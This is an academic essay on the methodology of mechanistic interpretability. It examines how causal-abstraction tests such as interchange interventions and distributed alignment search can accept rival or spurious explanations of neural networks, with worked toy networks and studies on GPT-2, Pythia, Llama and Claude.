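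Another proposal is to count only states that represent something. On the conditions that Geiger, Harding and Icard use, a state represents something only if it carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent it. They argue that even the circuit with D1 and D2 indirectly meets the first two conditions if we treat the operation that sets "first pair same" as a representational state. The third condition presupposes the choice it was meant to guide, because we can call a state mistaken only if we already prefer the simple algorithm to one with the error built in. An account that determined what a state represents independently of its causal role could help, but researchers would then need to know what a network's hidden states represent before they could test which algorithm it implements.

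Linguistic theory might provide limits on the maps used for language. In *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Salhan and Voudouris propose allowing only maps into subspaces that are consistent with known linguistic rules, and measuring how localized each representation is. Their example is a Turkish rule that turns "n" into the "ng" sound before "g". If a model has an internal feature for this rule, switching the feature off should produce "senge" with a plain "n", and switching it on should produce the "ng" sound in "sende", where it doesn't belong. Neither intervention should change "kitapta", which has no "n".

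These are predictions for future experiments, and they are more specific than most hypotheses in the field. But they mainly limit the algorithm, and the theorem is about the map. An unrestricted map could produce the form that every word on a list should take after an intervention. The linguistic rule restricts the map only if researchers also test the map on words they did not use to find it, or limit the subspaces in a way that does not depend on the results.

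The remaining option is to allow complex maps but penalize their complexity. Researchers debated the same issue with probes, the classifiers that read information off a network's activations. Some compared a probe with one trained on arbitrary labels, to see how much it could memorize. Others plotted accuracy against complexity, or measured how short a description of the data the probe allowed. Sutter and colleagues note that the debate was never settled. They have no principled way to weigh accuracy against simplicity in alignment maps either, and recommend deciding case by case, using linear maps where there is reason to believe that the variables of interest are stored linearly.

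Even without a way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy, we can learn something by holding the family of maps fixed and changing the network. In the larger Pythia model, an eight-layer RevNet had a perfect score before the model was trained, so its score is not evidence about what the model learned. The improvement of a one-layer RevNet is evidence, because the same kind of map, trained in the same way, fitted the model badly before the model could do the task and perfectly afterwards.

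## Several high-level models that fit the same network

Even if a researcher allows only simple maps, two different algorithms can pass the test on the same network. We then need to know whether they are compatible and, if they aren't, what evidence would favor one over the other.

### Three algorithms in one layer

This happens in the handmade network if we again add a layer at the front that only copies the four inputs. The rival algorithm compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4. Units H1 to H4 discard information needed for those comparisons, but the copying layer keeps all four inputs.

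In the rival algorithm, the copies of A1 and A3 stand for "A1 matches A3", and the copies of A2 and A4 stand for "A2 matches A4". These are separate groups of whole units, and the rule for each group only checks whether two numbers are equal. After we swap one group, the layer still contains four objects that are each 0 or 1, and the network answers correctly for any four such objects. Because there are only two kinds of object, the correct answer is the same however we pair them. The rival algorithm therefore passes all 256 swaps for each of its variables. The original algorithm, with its own grouping of the copies, also passes, as does a third that pairs A1 with A4 and A2 with A3.

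Only the original algorithm describes what the network does next, because no later layer records whether A1 matches A3. The algorithms also give different answers once there is a third kind of object. For the input 0, 0, 1, 2, the original's answer is "no" because only the first pair matches. The rival's answer is "yes" because A1 differs from A3 and A2 differs from A4. The network has gaps of 0 and 1, so its output is 0.01 and its answer is "no".

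A researcher who tried only the rival algorithm would have reported a perfect score, even with a simple map. At a layer that copies the inputs, any correct algorithm will pass if no two of its intermediate variables depend on the same input, so a perfect score there shows little more than that the network answers correctly.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions of the model allow only one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. The researchers trained networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, and kept the networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation.

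"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" distinguishes two strategies. "Where-then-what" first searches for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behavior, and then asks what the circuit computes. "What-then-where" starts with an algorithm and searches for activations that behave like the algorithm's variables when intervened on, as distributed alignment search does.

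One of their networks computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Under where-then-what, 85 circuits reproduced the behavior, and each had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of roughly 45,500 explanations of a function with only four possible inputs. Under what-then-where, two candidate algorithms had 159 perfect mappings onto the network. In another example, they found 59 circuits, and 4 of 56 candidate formulas were valid.

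A simpler XOR network shows how one circuit can have several interpretations. It has two hidden units, and its answer is 1 if Y is above 0:

- U = x1 + x2
- V = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- Y = U − 2V

| Inputs | U | V | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

We can read U as P, "at least one input is 1", and V as Q, "both inputs are 1". The last step could then compute "P and not Q" or "P differs from Q". These give different answers only when P is 0 and Q is 1, which no input produces. We can also reverse the reading of either unit, for example by taking U to mean "neither input is 1", and adjust the last step to fit. Two readings of each unit and two possible last steps give eight interpretations, all correct on every input.

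Reversing a reading changes only the labels, but the choice of last step changes what the model predicts under intervention. Suppose the base input is 0, 0 and we copy V from the source input 1, 1. U is then 0 and V is 1, so Y is −2 and the answer is 0. "P and not Q" predicts this, while "P differs from Q" predicts 1. The two predictions differ on only this one of the sixteen swaps of V, so the wrong interpretation, "P differs from Q", still has an interchange intervention accuracy of 94%.

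The large counts may therefore overstate how much the explanations differ. Two circuits might differ only in one connection that does nothing, and many interpretations may be relabelings of each other. The counts show that the usual criteria do not select a single explanation, but they do not measure how often the remaining explanations disagree about what the network would do.

### When the difference matters

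Having several models is sometimes harmless, because the models describe the network at different levels of detail and agree wherever both apply. In the handmade network, one model might have a separate variable for each of H1 to H4, while the three-step algorithm has one variable for each pair of units. Merging the finer model's values gives the coarser model. A researcher can use either, depending on how much detail the task requires.

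Having several models is harmful when they disagree about an input or intervention that nobody has tried. For example, the three ways of pairing the objects agree on every input made of 0s and 1s but disagree on 0, 0, 1, 2. An engineer who relied on the wrong one would make false predictions. The engineer can at least test the network where the models disagree, whereas no experiment on the network could decide between two models that agree about everything.

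### Two inputs that always agree

A small example shows how a restricted range of inputs can hide a harmful disagreement. A model has inputs X1 and X2. X3 copies X1, X4 copies X2, and the output X5 copies X3. Nothing depends on X4, so X1 alone determines the output. Suppose the inputs are always equal, so the only cases are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

In the high-level model, Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. The correct map matches Y1 with X1, Y2 with X3, and Y3 with X5, but a researcher might match Y1 with X2 instead and conclude that X2 drives the output.

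We can't detect the mistake by intervening only on the middle variable. For example, setting X3 to 1 on the input 0, 0 makes the output 1. The high-level values are then 0, 1, 1 under either map, as the chain predicts. The maps differ only on an input such as 1, 0, where the wrong one predicts an output of 0 but the actual output is 1.

One reply is that every causal model needs an assumption about the range of inputs. For any network and any finite list of inputs, we could build a second network that behaves the same on the list but differently on one other input. Tests on the listed inputs can't rule out such a difference, so the researcher should attach a condition to the high-level model, in this case "X1 equals X2".

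The model's predictions are correct if it is limited to the two permitted inputs. But the researcher would still be wrong that X2 drives the output, even for those inputs. The aim was to describe the mechanism, and limiting the inputs does not make that description correct.

The puzzle also depends on restricting which combinations of inputs are permitted, and an experimenter can often drop that restriction. If we copy X2 alone from the input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0), the output stays at 0, while the wrong map predicts 1. The resulting combination is not permitted, but swaps of hidden units regularly create combinations that no input produces.

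The remedy is harder to apply when two facts occur together in the data and nobody has noticed. Suppose that in every example the first pair is red if it matches and blue if it doesn't. A unit that records only the color could pass every swap test for "first pair same". To find the error, someone would have to consider color as an alternative explanation and construct a blue pair that matches.

### Tests that accept different models

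Researchers also use different tests, so two models may each have passed a test that the other would fail. Redwood Research's causal scrubbing replaces activations only where the hypothesis implies that the replacement makes no difference, so the network's output should stay the same on average. To test for locally consistent abstractions, researchers learn a state map for each variable and check that it gives the right value at the next step of the computation, without following the effect to the final answer.

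These tests can give different results for a network that computes the same values twice. Suppose we add duplicates of H3 and H4 to the handmade network, and the second layer uses the average of each unit and its duplicate. A researcher finds the original H3 and H4 and claims that they alone represent "second pair same".

The local test accepts this claim if all the activations come from one input, because the duplicates then always agree with the originals. But suppose an interchange intervention on the base 1, 1, 0, 1 swaps in the values of H3 and H4 from a source whose second pair matches. The duplicate of H4 is still 1, so the average is 0.5. The output is 0.5 − 0.495 = 0.005, and the answer is "no" where the algorithm predicts "yes". The same failure occurs whenever the second pair differs in the base and matches in the source, which happens in 64 of the 256 swaps.

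Other hypotheses divide the tests differently.

| Hypothesis | Accepts it | Rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| One of two duplicate parts does all the work | Local test | Interchange interventions |
| The network goes through extra steps that never affect the answer | Interchange interventions | Local test |
| Every step keeps all the information it receives and computes nothing | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions |

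Interchange intervention accuracy depends only on the final answer, so imaginary steps that don't affect the answer don't lower it. Causal scrubbing can't refute the hypothesis in the last row because, under that hypothesis, every detail matters and the researcher may not replace anything.

With the duplicates, each test gives the correct result for a different claim. The original H3 and H4 compare the second pair, but controlling only those two units isn't enough to control the answer. Before treating two published models as rivals, we should check whether "correct explanation" means the same thing for both.

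The number of variables swapped at once also affects which hypotheses pass. If three units each record the same match and the answer follows the majority, swapping any one of them has no effect, so a hypothesis that none of them matters would pass until someone swapped two together. Méloux and colleagues, whose measure includes such joint swaps, add that no measure of consistency can determine which of several valid abstractions is the best explanation, because that also depends on things like simplicity and the right level of detail.

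### A dispute about networks that combine permutations

Interpretability researchers have disagreed in this way about real networks trained to combine two permutations, or reorderings, of a five-item list. Such a list has 120 permutations, so the networks have to learn 14,400 combinations.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that the network represents each permutation as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Later that year, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) examined the same model and setting and concluded instead that the network relies on cosets. These are equal-sized sets of permutations, such as all those that move the first item to third place.

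Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both accounts had missed. The network learns a small set of vectors, and the matrices from the first account only rearrange these vectors. They used this to explain observations from both accounts, which were therefore less opposed than they had seemed.

They then compared the explanations by turning each into a proof about the network's accuracy. A program receives the weights and the explanation, and builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates the right answer's lead over the others in the idealized network, and how far the real network's outputs could deviate from the idealized ones. If the lead is larger than any possible deviation, the real network must be right on that input. The program must never overstate the accuracy,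 even if the explanation is false.

Trying all the inputs would give the exact accuracy, so an explanation is useful here only if it makes the proof shorter. For permutations of five items, the new explanation made the check three times faster than trying every input. This check guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks. Wu and colleagues could not prove anything useful with the earlier explanations alone.

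This is good evidence that the new explanation is more complete, at least for the networks with strong guarantees. It is weaker evidence against the earlier accounts, because someone else might find a better way to turn them into proofs. The method also measures how well an explanation accounts for correct answers, and two explanations could both account for them well but imply different results for an intervention.

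### Several good explanations or one best

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions the assumption that each network has one true division into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without supposing that only one of these levels is real. A neuron's firing can be a single step in one explanation and a process involving ion channels in another. Which level matters most depends on whether the researcher wants to control outputs, understand generalization or detect deception. Williams and colleagues consider causal abstraction consistent with this pluralism because it allows high-level and low-level descriptions to serve different goals.

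They apply the point to sparse autoencoders, which can split a network's activations into fewer or more features depending on the experimenter's settings. Researchers often treat this variation as a failure to find the true features. Pluralists can reply that a short list of broad features and a longer list of narrow ones may both be useful.

Pluralism is convincing for models at different levels of detail. But it does not make the rival pairing of objects acceptable, and I see nothing in pluralism that requires us to accept that pairing.

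Williams and colleagues judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention. The rival pairing fails by that standard once there is a third kind of object.

Other philosophers look for criteria that would rank competing explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect such criteria from the philosophy of science and give most weight to three of them:

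- Simplicity, which they measure by the number of things an explanation assumes, the length of its description or the length of the shortest program that produces it.
- Fruitfulness, the probability that the explanation gives to data nobody used in devising it.
- Being hard to vary, which means that no small change to the explanation would improve the balance between fit and complexity. They score this balance as the logarithm of the explanation's accuracy minus its complexity.

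They find that circuit explanations do poorly at unification, because researchers usually explain each task separately and rarely ask how the circuits relate. They consider proofs of the kind used in the permutation dispute promising, since these reward both accuracy and simplicity. (Jaburi also worked on those proofs.)

Simplicity counts against an explanation that needs a huge lookup table, but it can't distinguish between the three pairings. They are equally simple, because renaming the inputs turns any one of them into any other, and they fit the sixteen inputs equally well. Fruitfulness does distinguish between them, but only after someone tests the network on new objects, so settling harmful cases like this one requires more evidence.

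In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that generalizes has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its learned internal structure. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate states match the network's activations at every layer. This standard is stricter than requiring only the final answers to match, and it would exclude the rival pairing, which fits the copying layer but has no counterpart in the next one.

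Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument for uniqueness adapts a defense of scientific realism. It would be a miracle if a theory made many accurate new predictions and were nowhere near the truth, so we should believe that successful theories are roughly true. Likewise, an explanation that successfully predicts a network's activations layer by layer is probably close to the ideal one. But this argument gives us no way to choose between two equally successful explanations, and the XOR counts show that rival explanations can easily do equally well on weaker tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation for a given person depends on that person's concepts, purposes and need for precision. That allows the harmless kind of plurality even if the network has only one ideal explanation.

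Stronger assumptions about the network can also reduce the number of candidates. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing algorithm recovers a valid causal abstraction when the low-level causal graph has a low-rank structure, an assumption that suits systems where many genes or neurons have similar functions. The guarantee depends on this assumption, which a researcher would have to justify for the network in question.

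*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it pictures of people, and standard statistical methods found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper recommends that researchers treat an explanation as an estimate, report its uncertainty, and test it against explicit alternatives. For the equality task, a researcher would score all three pairings at every layer and then run the network on inputs like 0, 0, 1, 2, where the pairings' predictions differ.

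## Interventions that succeed through unrelated pathways

A swap test can mislead even when a researcher considers only one algorithm and uses a simple map. The swap may create a mechanism that produces the predicted answer through a path the network doesn't use on ordinary runs, and the researcher may then mistake it for the network's usual mechanism.

### Linking two directions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this can happen when researchers swap activations along a single direction, a fixed combination of units. The swap works only if the direction takes different values on the two inputs and changing it can change the output. These two properties can come from two unrelated directions. One may separate the inputs but affect nothing later in the network (causally disconnected). The other may be able to change the output but have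 the same value on every ordinary input (dormant). A direction halfway between them has both properties, so swapping along it can change the output.

Their example is a network that copies its input, x. It has three hidden units, J1 = x, J2 = 0 and J3 = x, and its output is 0 × J1 + 2 × J2 + 1 × J3. J1 is disconnected, J2 is dormant, and J3 carries the input to the output. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

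| | J1 | J2 | J3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run on 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary run on 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base after a swap halfway between J1 and J2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Base after copying J1 and J2 in full | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The halfway swap raises J1 and J2 equally until their sum matches the source's sum of 5. The output becomes 5, as it would if we copied J3. Copying both J1 and J2 in full leaves the output unchanged, because J1 has no effect on it and J2 is 0 in both runs.

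Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on the earlier task of completing a sentence about John and Mary with the right name. They used DAS to search two places in the eighth layer for a direction for the order of the names. The first was a block of 3,072 units that earlier researchers had found to contribute little to the task. Later layers receive only 768 combinations of these units, so at least three quarters of the block's dimensions are disconnected. The second was the residual stream, the running total to which every part of the model adds its output. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A score of 100% means the preference was gone on average.

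| What they swapped | Block of units | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at the location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the disconnected part hardly matters. No direction there is completely disconnected, so "disconnected" here means the part that the three most relevant attention heads do not read from. In the block, most of the effect depends on the disconnected part, and swapping all of the block's activations makes the model slightly more confident of the original name.

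They admit that the block might instead contain two signals about name order that normally cancel out, and that the swap might have separated them. They consider this unlikely, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones, and that direction can't reflect anything the block learned.

### Whether this is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend DAS, which several of them helped to develop. They point out that the test used on GPT-2 would also reject J3, the unit that carries the signal in the copying network. Raising J3 by 2 and lowering J2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so J3's direction also has a disconnected part. Without that part, moving J3's value from the run on input 5 into the run on input 1 gives an output of 1.8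 instead of 5.

Activations vary along whatever directions the inputs and earlier layers produce, and these directions have no reason to be orthogonal to the space that later layers ignore. Using a direction that lies partly in that space therefore need not be unfaithful. Wu and colleagues add that the copying network can be read as computing x − x + x, and so as copying the input in two ways. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden units gives the halfway direction the role of J3. In real models, they base the distinction on the boundaries between components that seem to do different jobs, such as attention heads and blocks of units.

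Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The direction in the block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of swaps, which they count as a failure to find anything. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction fitted this way may do no more than make the model return the source's answer.

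These objections are good. The removal test can't show by itself that a direction is illusory, and a 4.2% success rate would not have persuaded many researchers that they had found a variable. But the objections don't show that the halfway swap describes how the copying network works on ordinary runs. That depends on whether we have a reason to prefer the original units as variables, which is the same problem Franklin-Hall raised for interventionism.

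### Activations that ordinary inputs never produce

The state 3, 2, 1 never occurs on an ordinary run of the copying network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) shows that interventions often create such states. Suppose the ordinary states fill a circle of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the circle. With enough swaps, we can get a state outside nearly any shape other than a box lined up with the coordinate axes. In language models, three common methods, including a version of DAS, produced activations that differed from ordinary ones more than ordinary ones differ from each other.

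Some of these departures are harmless. A swap may change only directions that later layers ignore, or it may change the size of a number when later layers respond only to its sign. Others are harmful because they activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a network that receives four numbers, a, b, c and d, and assigns the input to class A if any of three units is active:

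- T1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- T2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)
- T3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

Each class has two ordinary states. Class A has (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates T1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates T2. Class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate nothing. A common way to turn a class B state into a class A state is to add class A's average minus class B's, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Both class B states then count as A, as the experimenter intended. After the addition, (0, 0, 1, 1) activates T1, as an ordinary class A state might, but (0, 0, 1, 0) activates only T3, which none of the four ordinary states activates.

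The damage may also appear only later. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a signal from elsewhere that favors it. The state that activates T3 switches to C once this signal passes 0.75, whereas ordinary states switch only at a threshold of 1.25 or higher. An experimenter who tested the swap only with a weak signal would not notice this difference.

They stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. Someone who only wants to control the output can use T3, but someone who wants to know how the network normally recognizes class A cannot. They also added a penalty to DAS that keeps altered activations closer to ordinary ones, and small penalties did not reduce the accuracy of the swaps. They warn that a smaller distance does not rule out a hidden pathway.

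In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test sentence, and switching them off showed which activation swaps had depended on them. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", the successful swaps that needed a planted pathway tended to produce activations closer to ordinary ones than the genuine successes did. On this task, a check that flagged swaps for being far from ordinary activations would therefore have tended to flag the genuine successes instead.

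DAS also readily used the pathways. When the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, 81–100% of DAS's successes on the same task came mostly through them. The share was at most 7% for GPT-2 on matching verbs to subjects, where the model's own signal is strong, but 17–76% for the larger models.

Liu and Chen had more success with later layers. They restricted each later neuron to the range of values it takes on ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside that range. This is reassuring only about pathways that push single neurons out of range, because the same check caught 80–94% of the planted cases of that kind but no more than 2.6% of those that used unusual combinations of normal values.

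### Parasite features

A swap can mislead even when it uses nothing dormant. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) begin with an ordinary English language model that chooses "is" or "are" to match the subject. They imagine a copy of the model with one extra neuron, which is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original.

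Let G be the extra neuron and N the model's value along a direction that controls the verb. The model produces a plural verb when N is above 0 and a singular verb when N is below 0. Suppose N is −0.5 for both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". We use the first as the base and the second as the source.

| | G | N | G + N | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man", ordinary run | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | is |
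| "The woman", ordinary run | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | is |
| "The man" after a swap halfway between G and N | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | are |
| "The man" after copying G and N in full | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | is |

The third row makes it look as if the subject's gender controls the number of the verb. The arithmetic is the same as in the copying network, but here the model uses N whenever a subject is plural, so N is not dormant and a value of 0.5 may be normal. The gender direction need not be disconnected either, since in a real model it might help choose between "he" and "she" while having no role in choosing the verb.

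Sutter and colleagues define the two ingredients as follows:

- A discriminative direction separates inputs by some feature. For some threshold d above 0, every input with the feature has a value above d along this direction, and every input without it has a value below −d.
- A steering direction controls some output. For some threshold s above 0, the network gives one output whenever the value along this direction is above s, and the other whenever it is below −s.

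A parasite feature is a match that uses a discriminative direction to push the network along a steering direction, although the network handles the two independently. Independence is not formally defined here, but there are two suggested signs of it. The two features may be unrelated in the training data, or moving along the first direction may not shift the point at which the second changes the output.

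### When a linear map can create one

With an invertible linear map, swapping one coordinate has this effect on the activations:

h_new = h_b + (r · (h_s − h_b)) w

The swap reads the difference between source and base along r and writes it into the base along w. With a rotation, r and w must be the same direction, and the swap can't amplify the difference. With a general linear map, the swap can read along the discriminative direction and write a much larger change along the steering direction.

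Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists if the two directions do not lie on one line and the states are well enough separated:

gap ÷ spread > (max + s) ÷ 2d

Here max is the largest absolute value of any state along the steering direction, and gap is the smallest distance between any of those absolute values and s. The spread is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two states in the same class.

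The condition ensures that one multiplier works for every swap. In a swap between classes, the difference is more than 2d, and the swap must move the base by more than max + s to guarantee the other output. In a swap within a class, the difference is at most the spread, and the swap must move the base by less than the gap to keep the output the same.

Suppose d is 1, the spread is 0.2, s is 1.5, and every state has a value between −0.5 and 0.5 along the steering direction. The gap is 1 and max is 0.5, so the condition is 5 > 1, and any multiplier between 1 and 5 works. With a multiplier of 2, a swap between classes moves the state by more than 4, and a swap within a class moves it by at most 0.4.

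A second theorem sets stricter conditions for rotations. It requires d to be greater than max + s and the states in each class to be tightly grouped along both directions. The numbers above don't meet these conditions, because max + s is 2. The gender example can meet them, so restricting DAS to rotations reduces the risk but does not remove it.

The proofs also require the network to give the algorithm's answers on ordinary runs, because swaps within a class don't change the answer. The rule "feminine subjects take plural verbs" fails this requirement because the model continues "The woman" with "is", so checking the model's ordinary answers would be enough to reject it. A parasite feature is much harder to detect when the algorithm gives the right answers.

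### Gender and verb number

The experiments used maps with only slightly more freedom than a rotation. Each map rotated all the activations, then applied an invertible linear transformation to two of the new coordinates. The swap replaced one of those two coordinates. All the interventions were in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had recommended as less prone to illusions.

In the first experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained maps on Pythia-1B with 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others. Every subject was singular. Swapping a feminine subject for a masculine one was supposed to make a plural verb more likely, and swaps within a gender were supposed to change nothing. The learned swaps had a strong effect on the held-out sentences, and plain rotations had a weaker one.

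They repeated this in two other models. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the new maps multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 on average, compared with about 8 for rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, the new maps multiplied the odds by about 12 and rotations by about 13, so the extra freedom did not help. Rotations may also have used a parasite feature in that model.

### A carry variable in two-digit addition

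Nobody believes that gender controls verb number in English, but researchers have seriously proposed that a language model doing addition stores whether to carry a one. No method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark had convincingly found this carry variable.

Sutter and colleagues tested the hypothesis in Llama-3.1-8B. For example, the base 27 + 64 requires a carry and the source 18 + 11 does not, so replacing only the base's carry with the source's changes the algorithm's answer from 91 to 81. After training on 34,400 pairs, the new maps reliably produced such changes on 1,000 held-out pairs, with the best results at layer 20. The model also gets ordinary sums right, so by the usual standards this would count as finding the carry variable.

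They then removed the two learned dimensions from the activations and had the model do ordinary sums. Its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. As a control, they removed two random dimensions in each of ten trials, and accuracy averaged 99.12% (± 0.13 points). The learned dimensions may therefore matter slightly more than random ones, but without them the model gets only about three more sums in a thousand wrong. A model with no other way to carry would get a large share of its sums wrong.

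This is strong but not conclusive evidence that Llama doesn't need the learned dimensions. Sutter and colleagues note that language models can compensate when researchers remove a component, so removing a part the model normally uses might lower accuracy only slightly. They could not run the same test on the gender rule because the model never follows that rule.

In their second check, they moved the states of test sums to many points in the learned plane, one at a time, and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry were clearly separated along one diagonal of the plane, but moving a state along that diagonal, within the area the ordinary sums occupy, did not change the answer. The answer rose or fell by 10 only when the state moved far enough along the other diagonal. The plane for gender and verb number showed the same pattern along two perpendicular directions.

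For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on a variable that Pythia-1B should actually use, namely whether the subject is singular or plural. The ordinary sentences already lay in the region for their own verb form, and the direction that separated the inputs also steered the output.

The position of the ordinary inputs is more informative here than the right angle between the two directions, because stretching the plane would change the angle but could not move an input from one output region to another. In the carry plane, the states with and without a carry lie in the same region, so copying both coordinates from source to base should leave the answer at 91, while copying only one gives 81.

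In a third check, Sutter and colleagues trained new maps in which a carry was supposed to shift the answer by an amount from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Every amount worked in at least 96.6% of cases. Carrying a one doesn't add any of these amounts to a sum, so success with 10 is little reason to think that this plane contains the carry variable. Llama may still store the carry somewhere else, or in a form that no linear map can isolate.

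A similar search in Llama found a swap that made the topic of a sentence control the model's sentiment label. When the source was about entertainment and the base was about food, or the reverse, the swap multiplied the odds of the intended label ("positive" or "negative") by 37 on average, even though the adjectives in the sentence did not change. Together with the other examples, this result suggests that suitable pairs of directions are common, although nobody has measured how often researchers have mistaken one for a real variable.

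### The process that normally occurs

Suppose Llama adds 27 and 64 on an ordinary run, and a researcher says that the carry made the tens digit 9. On the token-level view, this requires a particular process in that run in which the carry raises the digit. The learned coordinate has its "carry" value, so there is a state to pair with the high-level event. But if the match is parasitic, Llama gets the 9 in some other way, and the coordinate affects the digit only when an experimenter intervenes.

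The effect of changing the coordinate depends on how we change it, which is a problem for an interventionist who would call it a cause because changing it changed the answer. In the gender example, the last two rows of the table have the same value of G + N, the coordinate that the swap sets, but one gives "are" and the other gives "is". Spirtes and Scheines found the same ambiguity in total cholesterol. It doesn't show up under the alignment map because the experimenter must hold the other coordinate in the plane fixed as background.

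In the handmade network for the equality task, by contrast, the intervention works through the same process as an ordinary run. If we set H4 to 0 on the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first layer enters the state it has whenever both pairs match, and the later units respond as they would to an input with two matching pairs.

A fixed state map that passes every swap constrains the states more than the token-level view does, but the process it describes may still not take place on any actual run. Researchers need evidence beyond these swaps to support the claim that it does. They can remove the supposed variable, although other parts of the network may compensate. They can also swap the larger set of activations that contains it, although two signals that cancel out would give the same result as a signal the network never uses. If neither test has any effect, as with the block in GPT-2 and probably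 with the carry plane in Llama, researchers should not report that the network uses the variable there.

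## From tested inputs to general claims about a network

The claim that a network compares the first pair applies to every input of the relevant kind, but an experiment covers only a finite number of runs. For the handmade network, algebra covered all whole numbers from 0 to 199 at once. Researchers can rarely do this for a language model, so they need some other reason to expect similar results on untested inputs.

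### Causal graphs for a single prompt

The most modest kind of claim concerns one run of the network. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), published in March 2025 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, presents a method for diagramming the causes of a single output. The method first trains a substitute for the model's blocks of neurons, made of features, which are units that are rarely active and often correspond to a recognizable concept. By itself, the substitute is a rough copy. In an 18-layer test model, its top prediction for the next text token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts.

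For a given prompt, they therefore copy the attention patterns, which control how information moves between text tokens, from the original run. They also add an error term wherever the substitute and the original differ, so that the outputs match exactly on that prompt. In the resulting attribution graph, an arrow's strength is the activation of its source feature multiplied by the weight linking the two features. They then remove the least important features and arrows until a person can read the graph.

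Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a prompt requesting the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph has a path from "Dallas" features through "Texas" features to the answer, Austin, and a more direct shortcut. To check this, they intervened on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and replacing the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland changed the answer to Sacramento.

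This is good evidence for a token causal claim, but it implies little about other runs, as similar graphs for the handmade network show. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, H4 adds 1 to the output through G2 and subtracts 0.99 through G4, so its total contribution is 0.01 and the answer is "no". On 1, 0, 0, 1, G2 is at 0 and drops out of the graph, so H4 contributes −0.99 and the answer is "yes". On 1, 1, 1, 0, H4 is absent and H3 appears in its place. All three graphs are correct, but none contains the variable "second pair differs", which somebody has to propose after comparing many graphs.

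Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs" and write that they suspect similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but "cannot guarantee it". They got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published cases as a biased sample. They found features for a planned rhyme word in only about half of the poems they examined, and they don't know whether Claude had no plan in the others or had one that their features didn't capture.

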